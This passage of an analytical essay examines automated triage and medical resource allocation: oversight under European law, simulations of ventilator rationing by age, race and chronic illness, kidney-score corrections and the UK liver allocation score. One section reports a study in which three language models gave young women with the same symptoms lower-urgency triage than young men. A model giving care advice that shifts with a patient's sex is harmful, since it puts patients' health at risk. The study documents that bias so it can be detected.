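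A tool may also be less accurate outside its developer's own tests. The software company Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it, but a 2021 study found an AUC of only 0.63. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Epic responded that the tool improved outcomes in clinical studies and that a second version performs better.

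The flaw most relevant to Helen's case is that decisions are hard to contest. Wang and colleagues argue that she would need an explanation, access to the data about her and someone able to correct a mistake. Providing these takes staff time, and saving staff time is one of the main reasons for using the software. None of the eight programs seemed to offer an adequate way to object.

Human decisions are messy, but Wang and colleagues also see an advantage in them, because people can discuss bias and values while they decide. A program applies one definition of fairness to everybody, even though that definition is still open to debate.

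Their argument fits some triage systems better than others. People designed the SOFA score by hand, so it falls outside the definition even when a computer adds up the points. None of the eight programs rationed life-saving treatment. Much of the evidence that individual outcomes are hard to predict concerns social events such as crime. Wang and colleagues contrast these with more deterministic biological processes, which death from organ failure within days more closely resembles.

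Some of the alternatives the paper proposes don't put a person in charge either. One is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and another is to use broad categories that the public can understand and debate, as US states did when they offered COVID-19 vaccines to health workers and older people first. People can get simple categories badly wrong too, as Stanford's rules show. The paper therefore gives good reason to make developers prove their case, but less reason to have a doctor judge each patient.

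### What doctors and nurses want

*Triage and Allocation of Neurocritical Care Resources During the COVID 19 Pandemic* (Gessler, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of German specialists in neurological intensive care, conducted in March 2020, before the first wave reached its height. Fifty of the 96 specialists contacted replied. If 80 percent of intensive care beds were full, 78 percent of respondents would want an interdisciplinary team in the emergency department to triage patients. If beds ran out, 46 percent would want neurointensivists alone to decide about neurological patients.

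The survey asked which people should decide, so it doesn't show that these doctors would reject a machine, and 85 percent thought the SOFA score should influence decisions. Only 5 percent accepted a lottery, and Gessler and colleagues suggested that many people would find the loss of doctors' judgement unacceptable.

Some evidence suggests that this judgement is worth keeping. Joynt and Schwarz report that individual doctors predict death about as well as many common scoring systems, and occasionally better. Doctors in intensive care predict best when those treating the patient agree. Some scores also need up to 24 hours of data, and Joynt and Schwarz consider SOFA unsuitable for immediate admission decisions. Leaving admission to doctors might therefore lead to few extra deaths compared with using a traditional score. This evidence does not show whether the same is true compared with a good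 machine-learning model.

Nurses' organisations also want people to decide. The American Nurses Association held a meeting on AI in April 2026 and then published a consensus report. According to HIT Consultant's summary, the report states that nurses remain "the final accountable decision-makers".

Many nurses can't overrule the automated systems they work with. Advisory Board (2024) reported on a survey of US nurses, some of whom worked where automated systems predict patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs. Of these, 40 percent said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgement. The nurses in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* could overrule the software, so the restriction is a choice by the employer or the vendor.

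In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week trying and failing to find someone with the power to override the software that scheduled her shift. Scheduling is separate from triage, but it helps determine how many nurses are on duty to question a triage recommendation.

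Poor training is another obstacle. In a survey described in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 60 percent of nurses who had encountered AI at work said their employer hadn't trained them adequately to use it. A nurse who doesn't know when a tool tends to fail has little basis for overruling it.

### When a score counts as the decision

European law already gives people some protection against decisions that no human makes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. A law that authorises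 such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

The conditions are stricter for health data, which an automated decision may use only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under a law with safeguards. A patient who can't breathe can hardly consent freely, so in practice a European hospital that wanted software to deny patients ventilators on its own would need a law that allowed it.

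Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a hospital can't avoid Article 22 by having a doctor give each decision a token signature. The doctor needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. Otherwise the agency could avoid explaining the score by saying it had made no decision, and the lender wouldn't be able to explain it either.

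If the same reasoning applies in hospitals, a triage officer who always follows a computer's priority groups may not count as the decision-maker, especially if a policy forbids her to depart from them. But the judgment concerned loans and doesn't specify how often someone must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A doctor might agree with 95 percent of a program's recommendations because she has checked them and they are right.

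### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

The AI Act regulates the software itself. Annex III of the Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Article 14 then requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

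- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

A locked score doesn't necessarily breach these rules, because a nurse who can't change it may still be able to disregard it. If the hospital also requires her to act on the score, she lacks the power to disregard it that Article 14 describes.

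These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Software in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

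It is also unclear how much of triage the Act covers. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, so a program that adds up SOFA points probably falls outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exception. A model that ranks patients for intensive care beds might not count as emergency triage, but another entry in Annex III covers public bodies that use AI to evaluate eligibility for healthcare. The European Commission's guidance on that entry includes software that determines who may have a preventive screening and excludes software that only identifies who needs preventive care. A program that ranks patients who are all eligible for the same bed doesn't clearly match either example.

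Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that they decide each case. One overseer could watch a system allocate a hundred beds and never stop it. The Act does require two qualified people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. It has no such requirement for refusing someone a ventilator, whereas Germany's former triage law required two doctors to agree.

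Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum time for each case or require the overseer to hear from the patient. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause over-reliance. A developer can warn a triage officer not to trust the software too much, but can't give her another ten minutes to examine a file.

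### Bias, blame and too few staff

People who decide without software also discriminate. Of the specialists Gessler and colleagues surveyed, 61 percent favoured treating the youngest first, and 50 percent thought working in healthcare should count in a patient's favour, which can mean ranking patients by usefulness. Joynt and Schwarz warn that older patients already get too little treatment because of ageism.

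Defenders of human judgement can reply that doctors differ, so a patient whom one doctor undervalues may do better with another, while a biased program repeats its mistake everywhere. The hospital can use these differences by having several doctors decide. If each of three doctors has a 20 percent chance of wrongly ranking a disabled patient too low, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them do so is

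3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

A committee of three doctors would make about half as many of these errors as a single doctor if their errors were independent. But if all three learned the same stereotype in medical school, the committee may be no better than one of them. A committee also takes three doctors away from patients during a shortage.

Fatigue adds to the problem, and experiments have found that people often miss errors in a computer's advice. In *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a former emergency responder warns that oversight will become a "rubber-stamp" if policy ignores these weaknesses.

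A reviewer who only approves what the computer recommends may still take the blame for its mistakes. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the reviewer absorbs the blame for a system they hardly control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A nurse who formally makes the final decision but can't change a score or call for help is in this position. Since she can't answer for a choice she didn't have, the accountability argument implies that the hospital must either give her time, training and the power to refuse the recommendation, or blame the managers who withheld them rather than her.

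The position is hardest to maintain when many people are injured at once. Suppose three responders reach a train crash with 60 casualties. If each casualty takes 30 seconds to assess with a triage card, they finish in ten minutes. If they spend five minutes listening to each person and explaining the decision, they need 100 minutes, and someone who is bleeding heavily can die long before that.

The responders will use the triage card, though they can depart from it if, for example, one of them notices that a man who isn't answering is deaf rather than unconscious. Otherwise they apply values that somebody else settled in advance, much as a program would. Supporters of human decisions can accept this as an emergency exception, because nobody can owe a casualty a conversation if other people would die as a result. They could still ask for a fuller assessment as soon as more staff arrive, before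 anyone treats the colour of a casualty's tag as final.

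## How many lives limits on discrimination cost

Equal access led to five more deaths in the 100-bed example because the invented numbers made a bed more useful to one group. Researchers can't measure the real loss of life by experiment, because they would have to refuse patients ventilators to see who died. They instead simulate shortages using the records of patients who all received ventilators, as Grand-Clément and colleagues did in the Bronx.

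If a system correctly predicts how much each patient will gain and finds the best allocation, a limit on discrimination can't save more lives, because it only removes options. The same number of patients survive if the best allocation already complies with the limit, or if the forbidden information doesn't help predict who will benefit. Otherwise, fewer survive. A limit can save lives only where the system has made a mistake, such as relying on a score that overstates some patients' risk.

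### What a ban on using age costs

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) compared six triage rules on 3,707 admissions of adults who received ventilators at the University of Rochester's hospitals in New York State between April 2020 and May 2021. In about a third of the admissions the patient had COVID-19, and in 73 percent of all admissions the patient survived.

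The study used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random procedure many times and averages the results. The program draws 20 patients at random and sorts them into ten pairs. If there is one ventilator for every two patients, each pair gets one, and the allocation rule determines who receives it. The program records that patient's real outcome and counts the other patient as dead. It continues until it has covered every patient, and repeats the whole process 1,000 times.

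A lottery saves about 363 of every 1,000 patients. The table shows how many more each of the other rules saves, overall and per 1,000 patients in each group:

| Rule | Ranks patients by | All patients | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Ten-year age bands | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado | SOFA groups, chronic illness and age | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| SOFA alone | Exact score | 16.7 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
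| New York | Three SOFA groups | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland | Four SOFA groups and severe chronic illness | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

Ranking patients by age saves about 12 more lives per 1,000 than ranking them by the exact SOFA score, the best of the rules that ignore age. This difference is the best available estimate of how many more of these patients would have died under a ban on using age. Age strongly predicted survival in Rochester, where 93 percent of patients under 25 survived, compared with half of those over 85.

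The true number of lives lost to these limits could be higher, because a hospital allowed to use age could combine it with the exact SOFA score, which might save more lives than using either alone. It could also be lower, because a hospital that had to ignore age might find a better predictor than SOFA. Herington and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

The number of lives lost to limits on discrimination also depends on how severe the shortage is. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, ranking by age saves only about 5 more lives per 1,000 than a lottery, and 2.9 more than New York's rule. Herington and colleagues suggest that simplicity, transparency and public acceptance may matter more then. The differences between rules also shrink when there are very few ventilators, because every rule then turns almost everyone away.

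Ranking by age also saved the most life-years. It saved about 3,400 more per 1,000 patients than a lottery, while ranking by the exact SOFA score saved about 840 more than a lottery. People would therefore have chosen the same rule whether they counted lives or life-years. This makes the ban harder to defend by its results, so its supporters have to argue that ranking people by age is wrong even when it saves more lives.

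New York's rule performed poorly partly because its groups are so wide. About 86 percent of the Rochester patients had a score of 7 or less, which put them in the top group, so in about three quarters of random pairs, both patients would be in the same group and a lottery would decide between them. Wide groups have a moral purpose, because they treat patients with similar conditions alike instead of letting a single point decide who lives, but using the exact score saves 3.6 more lives per 1,000.

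### Why the rules that saved more lives were less equal

In Rochester, the rules that saved the most lives also had the largest racial gaps in lives saved. White patients were 64 years old on average, Black patients 56 and Hispanic patients 53. Ranking younger patients first therefore gave ventilators to 65 percent of Hispanic patients, 60 percent of Black patients and 47 percent of White patients.

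New York's rule brought the groups close together, mainly by saving far fewer Black and Hispanic patients. Herington and colleagues call this "levelling down", the philosophers' term for reaching equality by making some people worse off without helping the others much. The term fits the move from the exact SOFA score to New York's rule, which would save one more White patient per 1,000, but 25 fewer Black and 34 fewer Hispanic patients per 1,000.

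That description is less accurate for a switch from age to New York's rule, because the benefit is more than marginal. White patients made up three quarters of the admissions, so a gain of 9 per 1,000 among them means about 25 more survivors across the records. About 49 Black and 20 Hispanic patients would die who would otherwise have lived, so there would still be more deaths overall.

The link between saving lives and inequality arose because age predicted survival and the Black and Hispanic patients at these hospitals were younger, so it won't necessarily hold elsewhere. Herington and colleagues also suspect that their hospitals weren't typical. The Rochester area has two large hospital systems, and Black and Hispanic patients in poorer circumstances may have been more likely to go to the other one.

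In Boston the gap was in the opposite direction. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* describes intensive care patients in spring 2020. Black and White patients had similar median ages, 68 and 69, but 72 percent of the Black patients had COVID-19, compared with 32 percent of the White patients. The Massachusetts score, which combined SOFA with chronic illness or life expectancy, put 15 percent of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8 percent of all other patients.

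The study then simulated a shortage among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators. If only the top priority group received ventilators, 140 patients would go without. Of the 41 Black patients, 18 (44 percent) had survived in real life but would die in this scenario, compared with 29 percent of the other patients. In a milder shortage, with 30 patients going without, the figures were 5 and 3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

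Correcting the score might not have closed this gap, because the score predicted death about as well for Black patients as for White patients. A larger share of the Black patients were severely ill, perhaps because of poorer health and living conditions before the pandemic. Requiring equal access would therefore have meant giving some ventilators to patients who were less likely to survive.

The lottery that some critics of scoring prefer would have cost lives without clearly helping the patients they were worried about:

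| Shortage | Additional deaths with the score | Additional deaths with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 140 of 244 go without | 76 | 88 |
| 30 of 244 go without | 8 | 23 |

The difference was just short of statistical significance in the severe shortage, but very unlikely to be due to chance in the mild one. The lottery did not consistently reduce deaths in any racial group. However, only 41 Black patients were on ventilators, so the study could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit to them.

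### Chronic illness is a weaker predictor than age

The protection disability organisations most wanted was a ban on giving patients lower priority because of long-term conditions. These simulations report results by race or age, not disability, so the best evidence on how many more people would die under that ban comes from comparing rules that count chronic illness with rules that don't.

Results from Rochester suggest that the ban might not reduce the number of lives saved. Maryland's rule is much like New York's, except that it moves patients with a severe chronic illness down the list. In Rochester it saved 8.5 lives per 1,000, compared with 13.1 under New York's rule. Among Rochester patients of the same age and with the same SOFA score, those with more chronic illness were slightly more likely to survive. Moving them down the list would have taken ventilators from people who were likely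 to benefit.

*Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* found something similar in 40,439 admissions from before the pandemic. It compared New York's guideline with one by the doctors Douglas White and Bernard Lo that gave patients points for conditions such as dementia and chronic lung disease. White and Lo's guideline was worse at picking out patients who would die anyway. Of the patients it ranked lowest, 56 percent had survived, compared with 39 percent of those New York's ranked lowest, even though White and Lo's put only half as many patients in that group. A new version replaced White and Lo's guideline in April 2020, after complaints that the old one broke US anti-discrimination law.

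Survival to discharge doesn't measure life-years, which a supporter of the chronic illness points could say the points were meant to save. Maryland's rule saved almost exactly as many life-years in Rochester as New York's did.

The two guidelines also rarely placed the same patients in the lowest priority group. Only 1.6 percent of admissions were in that group under both, so many patients' chances would have depended on which guideline their hospital had adopted.

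Rewording a criterion to avoid the deaths that a ban on discrimination might cause can leave some of the discrimination in place. Donat, Mellati and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients*, tested French rules that gave the lowest priority to anyone aged 85 or over. They suggested changing this to "85 or over with at least one chronic illness", which they thought might satisfy anti-discrimination law without making the rules less effective. The new wording would protect healthy 85-year-olds, but an 85-year-old with mild diabetes could still rank below an 84-year-old with the same illness solely because of her age.

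### Taking a bed from a patient who already has it

Germany's former ban on ex-post triage may have been the deadliest of these limits. *Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Bartenschlager, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 1,083 intensive care patients in Augsburg to simulate a full 60-bed unit with 12, 30 or 60 people waiting. Each day for three days, a triage rule could give some patients' beds to people in the queue.

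About 24 percent of the patients in the unit died when nobody could lose a bed, as the law required. The death rate fell by up to 18 percentage points when doctors could reassign beds by SAPS II, a score of how ill a patient is. In a unit of 60, that is up to about 11 more survivors. The benefit was much smaller when few people were waiting and doctors could move only six patients a day.

These figures probably overstate how many deaths the ban causes, because they count only deaths among patients who get beds. Filling a unit with healthier people lowers its death rate even if the beds don't improve their chances of survival.

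Bartenschlager and colleagues also compared versions of the German triage score with and without age. Including age lowered the death rate by about one percentage point, and in most scenarios the difference wasn't statistically significant. This need not contradict the Rochester result, because both versions used SAPS II, which already gives patients points for being older. The comparison therefore shows that counting age a second time adds little, but not how ignoring age entirely would affect the death rate.

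Donat and colleagues' figures show more clearly how reassigning beds saves lives. The team applied the French rules to 225 COVID-19 patients on admission and again after seven to ten days. Refusing or stopping intensive care for the lowest-priority group would have led to the deaths of 32 patients who in fact survived. It would also have freed 1,225 days in intensive care beds, enough to treat 92 others, of whom 60 would have lived, for a net gain of 28 lives.

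A person who wants only to save the most lives and a supporter of the ban can accept the same figures and still disagree, because the first focuses on the 28 and the second on the 32. Some of those 32 would be patients already in a bed who died because doctors stopped treating them.

Reassigning ventilators can also lose lives if the rule is bad enough. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, applied New York's rules to 674 patients at one hospital system during the worst 15 days of spring 2020. About 164 patients would have been left without a ventilator, nearly all because staff withdrew it after a trial period. Of these patients, 44 percent had survived in real life, compared with 35 percent of those who received a reassigned ventilator. Withdrawing ventilators would have saved about 53 people and killed about 71. The difference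 between the two survival rates was again just short of statistical significance, but under these rules a ban like Germany's would probably have saved lives.

The problem was the lowest priority group, from which staff chose patients at random. Many of the patients they would have chosen had been on a ventilator for at least a week and weren't improving quickly, yet 61 percent of these patients survived. When Walsh and colleagues divided the group further by each patient's current SOFA score, the share of those losing out who would have survived fell from 44 to 25 percent. Staff would have withdrawn more ventilators under the new version, but the number of likely survivors who lost out fell from about 73 to 47.

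Neither version appeared to widen racial disparities, although race was missing from the records of about a third of the patients. In this case, a better ranking within the existing rules would have saved more lives than the rules did, without relaxing any protection against discrimination.

### A program with a penalty for racial gaps

The clearest sign that equal access and saving lives can go together comes from Li, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*. They trained a program to allocate ventilators by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many choices and learns which ones earn the highest reward. The reward each day was roughly

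survivors − deaths − μ × (ventilators in use) − λ × (racial gap)

The racial gap measures how far the mix of patients who receive ventilators differs from the mix of patients who need them. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty for this gap, and μ is a small penalty for using a ventilator. Li and colleagues trained the program on earlier patients and tested it on 5,271 later admissions, with 40 ventilators and demand peaking at 85. A survival score of 100 means that as many patients survived as would have without a shortage.

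| Rule | Survival | Black patients who got a ventilator | White patients who got a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2 | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| Youngest first | 77.2 | 81.7% | 72.9% |
| Three SOFA groups | 80.9 | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| Program without the penalty | 84.8 | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| Program with the penalty | 85.4 | 80.0% | 82.8% |

The penalty reduced the gap between Black and White patients from 12 percentage points to 3, and survival rose slightly. A penalty can't improve on the best possible allocation, so either the program's allocation without it was not the best possible or the rise was due to chance. Survival varied by about 0.2 points between training runs. The safest conclusion is that the penalty did not detectably reduce survival.

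The program without the penalty may have given fewer ventilators to Black patients because they needed them for longer, an average of 5.9 days compared with 4.3 for White patients. Favouring people who need a ventilator briefly lets a hospital treat more patients. This program met 82 percent of requests, compared with 76 percent for a lottery. HHS told hospitals not to pursue this kind of efficiency when a patient needs more time because of a disability.

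This method isn't ready for hospitals to use. Like any penalty, this one allows the gap to remain if closing it would lose enough lives. The program also has to keep a running count of how many people of each race have received ventilators and let the totals affect who gets the next one, which again raises the problem of direct discrimination.

Age did much worse here than in Rochester, where it beat every rule based on SOFA, partly because Li and colleagues tracked ventilators from day to day. A patient who recovers quickly frees a ventilator for someone else, and allocating by SOFA group met about 2 percentage points more of the ventilator requests than allocating to the youngest first. Herington and colleagues counted one ventilator per patient, however long the patient needed it. If Li and colleagues' method is more realistic, a ban on using age may cause fewer than 12 extra deaths per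 1,000, and in some hospitals it may cause none.

### How the assumptions affect the figures

The main results of most of these simulations assume that everyone refused a ventilator dies. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* defends this assumption for Boston, where hospitals had already added as many beds and ventilators as they could and used ventilators only after other treatments had failed. The assumption is less safe elsewhere, but its effect is easy to work out in a simple case.

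Let S be the number of patients who would survive if everyone had a ventilator, and V the number of survivors among those who receive one under a particular rule. If a share q of the patients who would have survived with a ventilator also survive without it, the total number of survivors is

V + q(S − V) = qS + (1 − q)V

The term qS is the same for every rule, so every difference between rules is multiplied by 1 − q. If q is 30 percent, a ban on using age in Rochester loses about 9 lives per 1,000 instead of 12. This assumes that the extra survivors are spread evenly. In practice they would probably be the healthier patients, like Anna in the earlier example, so rules that favour the healthiest would lose more of their advantage. Li and colleagues also tested a version in which refused patients didn't die immediately, and their program still did better than the existing rules.

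Another assumption is that one score, taken at the start, is enough. Herington and colleagues used only the score from just before each patient went on a ventilator, so their figures leave out later decisions to take patients off ventilators. Those decisions made up about 94 percent of the rationing in the New York City simulation. Scores also depend on when staff take the measurements. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* reports that using the worst measurements from the first 24 hours instead of the initial ones changed 60 percent of SOFA scores, and changed 19 percent by two points or more.

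Missing tests also cause errors. Researchers and hospitals usually count a missing result as normal, so patients who haven't been fully tested can look healthier than they are. In New York City, 31 percent of the patients in the top priority group lacked results for at least half of the six organ systems. Only 20 percent of these patients survived, compared with 40 percent of the whole group.

The studies are hard to compare mainly because their patients differed. The Rochester study had young Black and Hispanic patients and a mix of diseases, nearly all the New York City patients had COVID-19, and the French study had only 225 people. A simulation that applied many rules to the same patients, with daily reassessment, would be more informative than another study of a single rule.

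Walsh and colleagues have built a simulation of eight allocation rules, including policies from New York, Maryland, Pennsylvania, California and Canada, a lottery, and first come, first served. Two doctors checked patients' charts to see who met each policy's criteria for chronic illness, so the results could show what those criteria add. The methods appeared in May 2026 with a note that the results would follow separately, but the results do not seem to have come out by early December.

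### When correcting a score helps one group

Some protections against discrimination can save lives because they correct a mistake in how patients are ranked. For example, Miller and colleagues found that the SOFA score overstates Black patients' risk of death across the whole range of scores. Suppose two patients need the same ventilator and would die without it. A score gives the Black patient a 60 percent chance of surviving with it and the White patient 65 percent, but the Black patient's real chance is 70 percent. Correcting the score moves the ventilator to the Black patient, as equal treatment also requires, and saves an expected 0.05 lives.

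US kidney transplants provide a real example of such a correction. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from her creatinine, age and sex. For years, common formulas also raised the estimate for Black patients (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). One widely used formula raised it by 16 percent, so a Black patient who would otherwise have scored 19 got 22. A patient who isn't yet on dialysis earns waiting time only once the estimate falls below 20, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. Black patients therefore had to become sicker than other patients before their wait began.

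The network that runs the US organ list banned these formulas in July 2022. From January 2023 it also made hospitals search old records for Black patients who would have qualified earlier and credit them with the lost time. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the effect on 181,314 kidney candidates (HealthDay, 2026). By June 2025, 21,119 people had received a median credit of 1.7 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the average wait for a kidney at three to five years, so a credit of that size was a large move up the list.

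When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The change among all other candidates, 0.6 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. According to ConsultantLive, other candidates also had no significant change in transplants from deceased donors, the kind that the list allocates.

That doesn't prove nobody lost. A kidney can go to only one person, and there were about 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate. If the supply of kidneys had stayed the same, the other candidates' transplant rate should have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. That fall could be too small for a study to detect, and a slight general rise in transplants during the period may have hidden it. The loss was also spread over many people, who lost places in the queue that they held partly because of an error.

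The kidney correction depended on individual records, unlike a higher ventilator cut-off for every Black patient. Hospitals gave credit only to the Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. CU Anschutz reports that 32 percent of Black candidates' listings received credit in the first year. The network could do this years after the mistake because the candidates were still waiting. But a hospital that discovers an error in a ventilator score after the surge cannot correct it for the patients it turned away.

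## Whether a system can recognise the cases it should hand over

To catch a faulty score while the patient is still waiting, a hospital needs a trigger that works on her individual case. How hard this is depends on the kind of conflict. A programmer can check whether a ranking uses a forbidden attribute. A score that works badly for one group may look reasonable in every individual case, with the fault appearing only in statistics about many patients. People may not agree on how to test for a breach of dignity.

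### Checking for a forbidden attribute

If a hospital forbids ranking patients by sex, a programmer can test the system by changing a patient's recorded sex and running the ranking again. If the patient's place in the queue changes, the system has broken the rule and should stop.

Language models are harder to test because their answers vary from one run to the next. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same symptoms, including a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and changed only the patient's age and sex. The models sent young men to emergency care far more often than young women:

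| Model | Young women | Young men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The difference disappeared at age 65. The models tended to diagnose young women with a form of raised pressure in the skull that mostly affects women of childbearing age, and to recommend an ordinary appointment. For men, they kept a tumour or other growth among the possible causes. They rated the symptoms about equally severe in both groups.

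A doctor who read one of the answers about a woman might find nothing wrong with it, because the condition is more common in young women. To notice a problem, she would have to compare it with the answer for a man with the same symptoms, and one comparison might not be enough. Wong ran each version 30 times, but if a hospital ran each version once, Gemini would give the man and the woman the same recommendation about 77 percent of the time. Deleting the patient's sex from the notes would prevent the problem but would also hide information a doctor needs, such as a possible pregnancy.

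Such a check also covers only the attributes someone has listed. Until this month, British children who needed a heart transplant came behind adults in the queue whenever the donor was 16 or older. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that the transplant service changed the rule after doctors and families complained that children were waiting five times longer than adults. Anyone who read the rule could have found the problem. But *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Equality Act, Britain's main discrimination law, doesn't protect under-18s from age discrimination in services. A programmer who copied the list from the Act could therefore have left children out.

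### How the UK liver score counts survival

Proxies and unequal errors are harder to detect because no forbidden attribute has to appear in the code. In the opening case, the coma scale had no field for disability. Miller and colleagues found a gap of only about one percentage point between Black and White patients' death rates in Pennsylvania's top priority group. A hospital would need about 4,100 patients of each race to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual level of statistical significance.

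Britain's score for allocating donor livers is the best-documented example of a fault that only group figures revealed. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, replaced a regional system with a national one. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims for the change: more years of life from the donated livers, and fewer deaths on the waiting list. For each liver, a program estimates how long every matching patient would live with it and without it. The difference is her Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

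Comparing survival with and without treatment is the method that put Ben ahead of Anna, so the principle was sound. But the score counts only the next five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain that the developers chose five years because they had data for that period and not for longer. These are the same researchers who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*. Two invented patients show the effect:

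| | Isabel, 28 | Jack, 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without one | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| **Score** | **1.0** | **2.4** |
| Total years left, with a transplant | 35 | 15 |
| Total years left, without one | 6 | 2.5 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **29** | **12.5** |

With a transplant, most patients of any age live for most of the five years, about 4.5 on average. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how long each patient would survive without one. Younger patients would usually survive longer without a transplant, so they score lower. The score does not include the 30 years Isabel might live after the cut-off.

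Offering the liver to Jack is defensible, because he will probably die first without it, while Isabel may be able to wait for another. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved more lives than the system it replaced, though they suspect this came from better estimates of need and from sharing livers nationally. They don't think the health service was wrong to use an algorithm to allocate livers.

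The defence works only if younger patients move up once they become dangerously ill, and many apparently didn't. Seven patient organisations quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The study found that older patients whose disease was too mild to meet the minimum criteria for joining the list still had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe, urgent disease. A consultant at one of the largest transplant centres told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

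A longer follow-up period wouldn't automatically put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients with and without a transplant over a longer period. On average, a transplant added 4.9 years of life for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for those aged 70 or older. The youngest group gained less than the middle groups mainly because they lived longer without a transplant. These averages stop counting at a fixed point, so they still understate what young people gain, but they suggest that the right correction is harder to identify than the fault.

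### Why no single liver offer looked wrong

If the scheme had included a trigger from the start, a test for low confidence wouldn't have stopped the offer to Jack, because the program could have predicted correctly and with high confidence that he would gain more than Isabel over five years. A test for forbidden attributes would have flagged every offer or none, because age was part of the formula used for every offer. The designers had included it deliberately because it helps to predict survival.

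The two-run trigger would have made the faulty offer look like the better one, because it uses the system's own estimate of benefit to measure how much benefit a limit loses, and that estimate was wrong. It would count offering the liver to Isabel instead of Jack as a loss of 1.4 years, when the change would gain 16.5 years over their lifetimes. A person reviewing the case would see a very ill man at the top of the list and probably approve the offer to him.

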